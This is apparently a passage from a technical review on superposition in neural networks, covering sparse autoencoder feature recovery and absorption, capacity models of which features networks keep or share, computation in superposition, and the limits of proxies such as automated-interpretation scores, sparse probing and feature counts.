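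A different problem arises when one concept includes another. Suppose a network gives "dog" and "border collie" perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1 whenever a text mentions a border collie. The true code uses two units and has an ℓ1 penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by using this unit for border collies and a "dog" unit that doesn't activate on them. Researchers call this absorption. It can mislead anyone who uses the "dog" unit as a detector, because the unit looks monosemantic but misses some of the cases it should catch. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity doesn't solve the problem.

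Absorption occurs where the theorems' conditions fail. Because border collies are always dogs, no sample contains "border collie" without "dog", so the data don't cover every set of features. The two features also occur together 1/p times as often as they would by chance, where p is the frequency of "dog". This factor is very large if dogs are rare.

Splitting is a related problem, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a "dog" unit with separate units for different breeds. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get units, so a small dictionary misses features, but a large one may split them. The uniqueness theorems don't determine the right size, because they apply only when comparing dictionaries with the same number of columns.

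If autoencoders found a unique dictionary, two runs on the same data would learn the same features, up to order and scale. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that runs with different random starting points learn different features. This is good evidence that at least some runs miss the true dictionary, or that there isn't a unique one.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under a particular statistical model, a training procedure that adjusts the encoder's biases recovers every feature, even when features outnumber dimensions. It is still an open question how closely real activations follow such models.

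### Tests on made-up features

Researchers can test recovery directly by generating activations from directions they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of units and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest units on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs with looser limits on the number of active units recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The three designs' reconstructions still explained about 67% of the variance.

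The researchers then varied the features' frequencies over more than four orders of magnitude to match language more closely. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. A few common features account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

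This test was severe because it had only half of the roughly 200 dimensions that the sparse-recovery formula m ≈ C·k·ln(n/k) gives if C is 2. Even someone who knew all the directions might not have recovered the codes exactly. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions could still be recovered.

Tang and colleagues report much better results on an easier problem, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about 10 active at a time. BatchTopK recovered 84.8% of the features and TopK 84.9%, at a stricter cosine threshold of 0.95, while ReLU autoencoders recovered none. The two tests differ in too many ways to show what caused the improvement, but the results fit the theory's prediction that recovery is easier when features barely outnumber dimensions.

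### Do autoencoders beat random directions?

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. These measure how well short descriptions predict when a unit activates, how well single units identify known concepts, and whether changing units edits the model's answers cleanly. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, by comparing normal autoencoders with ones that had little freedom to learn their directions. In the most successful of these baselines, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

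This baseline explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.73 on editing and 0.88 on interpretability, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 and 0.90. Baselines with completely fixed decoder directions did worse, explaining about 57% of the variance and scoring about 0.55 on editing. Across all the baselines, layers and models tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. Trained autoencoders therefore usually beat random baselines, but often by a surprisingly small margin.

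The 0.8 limit leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, which may be enough to make a unit useful. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts that maximum to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68. The scores therefore can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of autoencoders.

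### A language model with known vectors

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a test on natural language in which the true features are known (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, *Sparse Transformer*). They used a small language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer's output is a sum of 8 vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. The vectors have 256 dimensions, so the outputs contain heavy superposition, but the researchers can read every vector directly from the model's weights.

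The researchers trained an autoencoder to reconstruct one layer's outputs, and a transcoder to predict the same outputs from the layer's inputs. Both had 8,192 units and kept 8 active. For each true vector, the researchers found the closest learned direction and calculated the cosine between the two, then averaged the results. The autoencoder scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, equivalent to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. A set of 8,192 directions drawn uniformly at random would score about 0.24.

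The data matched the autoencoder's assumptions exactly: every output was a sparse, non-negative sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary, and the autoencoder had the right size and sparsity. The problem also looks solvable when the directions are known, since the sparse-recovery formula with C = 2 gives a requirement of about 110 dimensions and there were 256. The autoencoder's squared error, as a share of the outputs' variation, was 0.038, against 0.010 for the transcoder. Because the autoencoder never reached a perfect fit, its main problem was probably a shortcoming in its encoder, its training or both, rather than a rival dictionary that fitted perfectly. However, the vectors came from a model trained on real stories, so they were not guaranteed to be equally common or independent, as the efficient-recovery theorems require.

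Korznikov and colleagues say the transcoder does better because it has to imitate a computation, which rules out some convenient but wrong decompositions. The encoder probably matters too. The original layer selects its 8 vectors from its input in a single step, so a one-step encoder can make the same selections. The autoencoder has to work backwards from the compressed output, and there may be no one-step encoder that can do that. With other sparsity levels and two other designs, the transcoder still scored at least 1.5 times as high as the autoencoder.

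That ranking may not hold everywhere. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, a transcoder recovered 23.6% of features, compared with 84.9% for a TopK autoencoder. However, that benchmark scored encoder directions, and its transcoder mapped one artificial representation to another instead of imitating a trained layer. Even in the more favourable test, a mean cosine of 0.709 is well short of recovery. Recovering features from an ordinary model would probably be harder, because nobody would know the true values to set for the number of units and the sparsity.

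### What would make recovery easier

Training could make recovery easier by lowering the coherence μ, because both the guarantee for known directions and the one by Arora and colleagues allow a number of active features roughly proportional to 1/μ.

Having fewer features active together would help with almost every obstacle. It reduces interference and makes the spark condition easier to meet. If only one positive feature is active at a time, the largest reading identifies it. But each feature then appears less often. For 100,000 features, going from 16 active to 4 raises the number of samples given by the formula from about 740 million to 7 billion.

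Less correlated features would bring the data closer to the theorems' conditions and weaken the incentive for absorption. Training has less control over these correlations, since every border collie is a dog however the model is trained, but it can affect which properties get separate directions. More even feature frequencies would help autoencoders find the features they now tend to miss, though these frequencies also depend largely on the text.

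Reducing the number of features to the number of dimensions would make the largest difference. The method of Spielman and colleagues could then recover the feature directions even if they overlapped considerably, provided the directions were linearly independent, the data had little noise and no more than about √n of the n features were active at once.

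## What superposition buys a network

If a network represented only as many features as it has dimensions, those features would be much easier to recover, but the network would lose the benefit of the ones it dropped. Training produces superposition because, when features are rare, representing one more of them usually lowers the loss by more than the added interference raises it. How much the loss would rise without superposition therefore depends on how many features the network would have to drop, how often they occur and how much each one affects the loss.

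### Dropped, shared or given a dimension

In the toy model, each feature has an importance Iᵢ, which is the weight the loss gives to errors in that feature. Elhage and colleagues began with a version that has no ReLU. Its training loss behaves roughly like

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum on the left shrinks when the network represents a feature with a vector of length 1. The sum on the right is interference, which grows with every overlap between vectors. In this linear network, an overlap always adds at least as much to the right sum as it removes from the left, so the best solution is to represent the m most important features with vectors at right angles and drop the rest, no matter how rare the features are.

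Adding a ReLU removes negative interference, so most of the remaining error comes from inputs on which several features are active at once. These inputs become less common as the features become rarer.

In the earlier example of two features and one dimension, both features mattered equally. Now let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. Each is active with probability d, at a strength drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and there is no bias. If the network drops the second feature, its squared error averages 1/3 whenever that feature is active, so the expected loss is Id/3. If the two features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + I)d²/6. Sharing beats dropping the second feature when

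d < 2I/(1 + I)

and it beats dropping the first when d < 2/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing pays only when the features are active less than about 18% of the time. Above that, the network does better to drop the second feature. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is again 18%, but above it the second feature takes the whole dimension and the first disappears.

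Elhage and colleagues checked this kind of calculation by training ten small networks at each of many settings, with I between 0.1 and 10 and d between 1 and 0.01. The trained networks fell into the same three regions, in which the second feature was absent, shared the dimension or had it alone. The boundaries were sharp because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross, even though the loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with d and I. The researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and found it again with three features in two dimensions.

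Tom McGrath found a fourth outcome, in a calculation that Shi and colleagues highlight, for features that are both important and often active. Both arrows point the same way with length 0.71, and the network outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each. If the two features are equally important and always active, and the network has no bias, the loss is a quarter of what it would be if the network dropped one feature.

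With more features, superposition starts among the less important ones and spreads to the more important ones. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became rarer, less important ones began to share dimensions while the most important kept their own, and eventually all the features shared dimensions.

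### Dividing a fixed amount of capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave a more general account of these outcomes. They define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, ½ for each of two features pointing in opposite directions, and 2/5 for each feature in the pentagon. The capacities can't add up to more than m, so representing one feature more cleanly generally means representing another less cleanly.

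When a network allocates capacity optimally, extra capacity reduces the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that occupies part of a dimension. Otherwise, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if even the last bit of its capacity reduces the loss faster than λ, and gets nothing if even the first bit reduces it more slowly. Features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase instead, the best allocation gives each feature a full dimension or nothing, so there is no superposition.

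Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute Σvᵢxᵢ² with fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

L = (κ − 1)Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is nearly always zero and occasionally large. As κ rises, errors in the features themselves count for more and interference counts for relatively less. When κ is above 3, the best network treats each feature as follows:

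| Importance of the feature | Best allocation |
|---|---|
| Up to 2λ/(κ − 1) | Dropped |
| Between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ | Shares dimensions |
| λ or more | Has its own dimension |

At κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution, the middle range disappears, so nothing is shared. Suppose a feature is active with probability p, always at the same strength, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its kurtosis is then 1/p. If it is active a third of the time, κ is 3 and sharing never helps. If it is active 1% of the time, sharing helps for importances from about 0.02λ to λ, a nearly fiftyfold range. At 0.1%, the range is about five hundredfold. The rarer a feature is, the wider the range of importances over which the network keeps it in superposition instead of dropping it.

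This result describes the best possible network for one artificial task, and training might not find it. The detailed geometry also differs between models. The squaring network put all its shared features into one large group, where they interfere with each other, while the ReLU networks formed many small groups. But the results for which features a network keeps, shares and drops are the same in both toy models.

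### Weight decay as a dial

Liu and colleagues measured how superposition affects the loss by varying the amount of it in otherwise identical toy networks. They controlled it with weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Positive decay pulls the feature vectors towards zero, so the less useful ones disappear. They also used negative decay, which pushes every vector's length towards 1 and so keeps rare features represented.

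The fraction of features with vectors longer than ½, written φ½, measured how many features the network represented. This cutoff worked well when decay was positive, because the lengths then clustered near 0 and near 1. With negative decay, φ½ was close to 1, so the network represented almost every feature. With moderate positive decay, it was close to m/n, or about one feature per dimension. Very strong decay removed even features that could have had their own dimensions.

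In the networks with little superposition, the loss came almost entirely from missing features. If pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, the loss was close to

L = (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over the features the network dropped

The 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature, since strengths ranged evenly from 0 to 2. Widening such a network only lets it keep a few more features, which are rarer than the ones it already has. If feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^1.2, the theory predicts the loss falls as 1/m^0.2 when features greatly outnumber dimensions, so making the network ten times wider would reduce the loss by only 37%.

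With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, so a network ten times wider had about a tenth of the loss. This happens because the network represents nearly all the features, so the error comes from their overlaps, and the average squared overlap falls as 1/m. The experiments used 10,240 features, widths from 8 to 1,024 dimensions, and three patterns of feature frequency. The fitted exponents were 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they fell as a power of rank, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower losses.

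The loss falls faster than 1/m if a few features are much more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues saw this when feature frequencies fell faster than about 1/rank^1.5, and how fast the loss fell then depended on the frequencies. They observed this change but did not derive it from the model.

### Evidence from language models

To see whether language models behave like the strongly superposed networks, Liu and colleagues examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, again treating each token as a feature. Every token had a vector of substantial length in the final matrix, although these models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and at most several thousand dimensions. Token frequencies fell roughly as 1/rank. The researchers then measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted the formula

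L = C/mᵃ + constant

The fit used the same C and a throughout, with a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The constant is needed because no model can predict the next word perfectly. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another set of models, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The fit between the observed losses and 1/m, where m is the model's width, counts against the idea that language models represent only as many tokens as they have dimensions. When token frequencies fall as 1/rank, ignoring the remaining tokens would make the loss fall only with the logarithm of the width, much more slowly than 1/m. The fit is weaker evidence that interference causes the observed losses, because other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. In one of them, many parameters do the same job and their independent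 errors average out. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) separates the effects of width, depth and training time by giving each its own term in the loss formula. The losses of the Pythia models fit well with one term falling as 1/width and another as 1/depth. This makes the width result more credible but doesn't identify its cause. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

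Weight decay may also work differently in a language model. Language models develop strong superposition without any term that pushes vector lengths towards 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that the usual loss for predicting tokens is partly responsible, because it rewards giving even an unimportant token a vector that points away from the others. Raising the weight decay might therefore make the model worse without producing one feature per dimension. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition instead, so that small models can match larger ones.

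### What a network without superposition would miss

The formula for dropped features gives a rough idea of the price of banning superposition. Suppose there are a million features and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The frequencies then add up to a total proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.39

If every occurrence matters equally, a network with 1,000 dimensions and one feature per dimension would do best to keep the 1,000 most common features. The first 1,000 terms of the sum come to about 7.49, so the network would miss (14.39 − 7.49)/14.39, or about 48%, of all feature occurrences. To miss only 10%, it would need about 237,000 dimensions. A square weight matrix connecting two layers of that width would have about 56,000 times as many entries as one connecting two layers of 1,000.

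The result depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall:

| Dimensions | Missed if frequency falls as 1/rank | Missed if it falls as 1/rank^1.5 | Missed if all features are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 90% |

In the 1/rank case, each tenfold increase in width recovers another 16% of all occurrences. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the share of occurrences missed only from 48% to 43%. By contrast, doubling the width of Liu and colleagues' strongly superposed networks roughly halved the loss.

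The million features and the assumption of one dimension per feature are illustrative. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1/rank, but nobody has measured the frequencies of all the features inside a language model, and rare features may matter more or less per occurrence than common ones. A real network could also save resources in ways the example ignores, for instance by computing a feature only when it is needed.

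### Computing with shared neurons

A network stores features, and its layers also combine them into new ones, such as a feature for "a question about chemistry" from separate features for questions and for chemistry. If a layer can compute more new features than it has neurons, removing superposition would reduce the number of features it can compute as well as the number it can store.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

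Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are present. The average activation of the neurons connected to both "question" and "chemistry" then indicates whether both features are present. Other features may activate some of those neurons, but if few features are present at once, the average stays close to the right answer. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. If the inputs are also in superposition, the number needed grows roughly as √n.

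These results describe growth rates, and the actual numbers can still be enormous. Shi and colleagues note that the logarithmic factor in the simpler case, log₂⁸ n, is about 25 billion for a million features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so even taking that factor at face value, the saving would be about twentyfold.

Small errors could also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that clean up the interference. They sketch a proof that a network with roughly n^(2/3)·k² neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit of width n on all but a negligible share of allowed inputs. Here k is the largest number of features active at any stage.

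Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on how far superposition can go by counting. If a network design can carry out any rearrangement of n features, depending on how its parameters are set, it needs a different setting for each of the n! rearrangements. Its parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(n!) bits. For a million features that is about 18.5 million bits, which would fill a single square matrix of at least 1,075 rows and columns with 16 bits per entry.

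The same argument covers networks that compute any chosen list of n pairwise combinations. In both cases the parameters need on the order of n log n bits, even if the network can get a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below one half. An m × m matrix has m² entries, so a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per entry needs on the order of √(n log n) neurons. So m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features, though they can store exponentially many.

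Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit, with about √n·log n neurons. When inputs feed into few outputs, the network assigns each output a random group of neurons. Each of the output's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the group, and a bias of −1 leaves those neurons active only if both inputs are present. The groups overlap, so the next step averages over each group and removes small values. The neuron count grows with the number of active inputs, k, by a factor that includes k·2ᵏ, which is about a million when k is 16.

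Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design flexible enough to compute any list of outputs, and a particular function may need a much smaller network. Hänni and colleagues' network for all pairs computes about n²/2 outputs with roughly √n neurons. It can go below the limit because it always computes the same list of outputs, so its parameters don't have to record a choice among many lists.

The limit on parameters also holds for networks without superposition. A network with a separate neuron for each pairwise combination needs n neurons to compute n combinations, but each neuron needs only two incoming connections and a bias, so the network has about 3n non-zero parameters. Adler and Shavit's shared network has about n log² n. In these tasks, superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the number of parameters. A much wider network with most of its connections set to zero could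 in principle compute the same features separately, but it would have far more neurons to store and run.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. The best-known trained example came from Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025. Their network had 50 neurons and had to output the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs, most of which were zero. Computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

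Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The original network passed its inputs through a fixed random matrix and added them back to the output, which mixed a little of each input into the others. They showed that training it was equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

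y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small mixing weights. The network could lower its loss by fitting the unintended term Mx as well as by computing more ReLUs.

When the researchers set the mixing weights, M, to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network already trained with M lost its advantage when they continued training it without M, so M did more than help training find a good solution. Larger mixing weights lowered the loss, up to a point, and the neurons mainly read from and wrote to the 50 directions most prominent in M. These results are strong evidence that the mixing produced the advantage, although the researchers couldn't fully explain the trained weights. Weights they constructed from M alone beat 0.0833 but didn't match the trained network.

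Training can find shared computation, although it failed to in the example. In a 2026 follow-up described by Shi and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the clean version of the task. With squared error, it again computed half the functions and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it spread the errors almost evenly over all 100 functions. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. The network's outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

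Toy models trained with squared error readily store information in superposition, but shared computation on this task required a different loss. The computing power an ordinary language model gains from superposition is therefore less clear than the storage it gains.

Computation in superposition also makes it harder to tell which features a network uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, a linear readout can detect whether any given pair of features is present together. A researcher could find such a combination in a trained network even if no later layer used it. Removing that combination would not hurt the network's performance, so a count of detectable features can overstate how much removing them would.

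### Where removal should cost most

If a network's width stays fixed, removing superposition should raise the loss most when useful features greatly outnumber dimensions, each is rare, and they are similar in importance. When features are rare, sharing a dimension causes few errors, so dropping some features makes the network only slightly more accurate on the rest. When features are similar in importance, no small group of them accounts for most of the reduction in loss. The table's last column shows the extreme case, where a network with 100,000 dimensions still misses 90% of feature occurrences.

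Removing superposition should reduce performance only slightly on a narrow task in which a few common features matter most, and hardly at all in a network that already has enough dimensions for every useful feature. A general language model would probably suffer more, because so many of the features useful to it are rare. If it dropped the rarest ones, it could predict everyday text almost as well as before but lose much of its knowledge of obscure subjects, and its average loss would understate this.

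## How to tell whether superposition has fallen or only moved

Nobody can count a real language model's features, so researchers judge whether a training method has reduced superposition by using proxies, which are measures that should change when superposition falls. But a proxy can improve for other reasons. Training may line features up with neurons without changing how much they overlap, or reduce overlap in one part of the network and leave it in another. The network may also have dropped features.

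### Automated-interpretation scores

In automated interpretation, one language model is given passages that strongly activate a neuron or autoencoder unit of another and writes a short description of that unit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains three ways to score the description on other text. In simulation, a language model predicts the unit's activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

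A high score means that a short description predicts when the unit activates. It doesn't show that training produced the unit or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions. Units from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. A training method could therefore raise this score by producing more units that respond to single words, without reducing superposition among more abstract features.

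Descriptions based on the strongest activations can also miss a unit's other uses. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16 of the 20 examples that most strongly activated one neuron were German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also activated on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts with a concept and looks for neurons that detect it. A researcher labels text as containing the concept or not, selects the k neurons that best separate the two groups, and trains a linear classifier on those neurons alone. (Here k is the number of neurons, not the number of active features.) The usual score is

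F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged examples that contain the concept and recall is the share of examples with the concept that the classifier flags. If one neuron does about as well as 64, the concept seems to have its own neuron. If the score rises with k, several neurons carry the concept, which may indicate superposition.

When several neurons together detect a concept better than any one of them does, the cause may be composition rather than superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a network represents "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Any one of these neurons detects the concept poorly and the three together detect it well, but nothing is in superposition.

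A high score with one neuron doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic, because the test examples may not include its rarer uses. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for titles of research papers, but such titles made up less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section titles. They consider monosemanticity extremely difficult to prove, because proving it means ruling out rare responses across billions of tokens.

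Some concepts are also easy to predict without any learned representation. In a study of chess models that Shi and colleagues review, probes on a network with random weights scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, because the ability to castle correlates with the move number.

Probing results also depend on which neurons and text are tested. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used sparse probing to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers probed every layer and expert and reported the best result for each concept. This suits their aim of finding the cleanest representation, but a model with more experts has more chances of producing a good result. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the model sent to it, which leaves out some text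 that might have activated its neurons for unrelated reasons. They tested 58 concepts, so their results don't show what happened to the thousands of rarer features where superposition should be greatest.

### Class-selectivity entropy

For image models, researchers often measure how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over labelled classes. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, use

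M = (Hmax − H)/Hmax, with H = −Σ p𝒸 ln p𝒸

where p𝒸 is the share of the neuron's activity that comes from class c, and Hmax is the logarithm of the number of classes. A neuron that responds to one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

The formula treats the classes as if they were the features. With 100 classes, a neuron that responds equally to teapots and goldfish scores 1 − ln 2/ln 100, or 0.85. A neuron that responds only to fur, when 30 of the classes have fur, scores 0.26. The measure therefore wrongly ranks the polysemantic teapot-and-goldfish neuron above the monosemantic fur neuron.

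### Counting active autoencoder features

Another approach is to train the same kind of autoencoder on two networks and compare how many units each autoencoder uses. The simplest count, often written L0, is the average number of active units per input. L0 estimates how many features are active at once, so it can fall while the total number of features in the network stays the same.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the total instead. They calculate each unit's share pᵢ of all the autoencoder's activity over many inputs, and then

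F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Superposition is measured by dividing F, the number of "effective features", by the number of neurons. If all units are equally active, F equals the number of units. In 100 toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

This measure gives little weight to rare features. Suppose four features share three neurons. If they are equally active, F is 4 and the measure is 1.33, which indicates superposition. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F falls to 2.56 and the measure to 0.85, which indicates no superposition, even though four features still share three neurons.

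The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues found that, as they enlarged the dictionary, F levelled off with a suitable sparsity penalty but kept rising with a weak one, because the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with identical settings.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, shows how far neuron measures and feature counts can diverge. Earlier work found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, apparently because the network spreads each feature over several neurons to guard against losing any one of them. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Accuracy also fell, so some of the reduction may reflect a less capable network.

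Ranka and colleagues also found that the apparent improvement depended on the measure when they tested image models trained with a penalty that makes neighbouring neurons similar. Class selectivity hardly changed, at 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. The average number of active autoencoder units fell by 11%, a modest improvement. The improvement was large in a causal test, in which they took the 16 neurons most active for a class and copied their values into the model while it processed a different image. Without the penalty, this affected the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random neurons. With the penalty, it affected the output 2.79 times as much.

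The penalty also reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active units across the paper's nine networks. The counts themselves may be unreliable, since the paper describes an autoencoder that keeps 32 units active but reports averages above 1,100.

### Overlap between directions

Overlap is the closest of these measures to the definition of superposition. In a toy model, the feature directions are known, so their dot products give the overlap exactly. The capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues uses these dot products to calculate the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies.

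A feature's length matters as well as its capacity. If a feature's vector is at right angles to all the others but only one-millionth as long, its capacity is 1 even though the network has effectively dropped it. Low scores can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a toy model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, which leaves each feature at most an eighth of a dimension on average. Every feature scored about 0.08 on a closely related measure, so a cutoff of 0.1 would have classed them all as missing. But their average squared length was 1.40, so the model represented every one.

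In a real network, researchers first have to estimate the feature directions, usually with an autoencoder. Feature splitting can then raise the measured overlap, and the measurement leaves out the overlaps of any rare features the autoencoder misses.

### Circuit size

A circuit is the small part of a network said to carry out one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measure how small that part can be. In their circuits, the nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, and the edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

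One test measures circuit size on 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that achieves a loss of 0.15 when every other node is frozen at its average value. The reported circuit size is the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks, so that one very large circuit doesn't dominate.

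Unlike the neuron measures, circuit size takes connections into account. Gao and colleagues call it only a proxy for interpretability, since a small circuit can still be hard to understand. The measured size depends on the tasks, the search algorithm and what replaces the removed nodes. The full network never runs with most of its nodes frozen, so a small circuit may not be faithful to what the network normally does, and researchers dispute whether the circuits found in these models are. Sparse weights also don't directly make the residual stream sparse.

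More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have understandable roles, using ordinary dense models as a comparison.

### Clean neurons with a crowded residual stream

A small example shows how the neuron measures can improve while superposition stays the same. Suppose a residual stream with two dimensions carries three features, A, B and C, with arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. A layer with three ReLU neurons reads from it. In the "mixed" version, each neuron reads in the direction opposite a different feature's arrow, and in the "clean" version, it reads along that arrow. The table shows the values of the three neurons when at most one feature is active, at strength 1.

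| Active feature | Mixed layer | Clean layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, ½, ½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | ½, 0, ½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | ½, ½, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each neuron responds to two features in the mixed layer and to one in the clean layer. On these inputs, both layers carry the same information. In the mixed layer, for example, adding the second and third neurons and subtracting the first gives the strength of A. The next weights can do this arithmetic, so the two networks can make identical predictions.

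If the four rows are equally common, the best one-neuron probe for any feature has an F1 of 0.67 in the mixed layer and 1 in the clean layer. Class selectivity rises from 0.37 to 1. But the residual stream is the same in both networks and holds three features in two dimensions.

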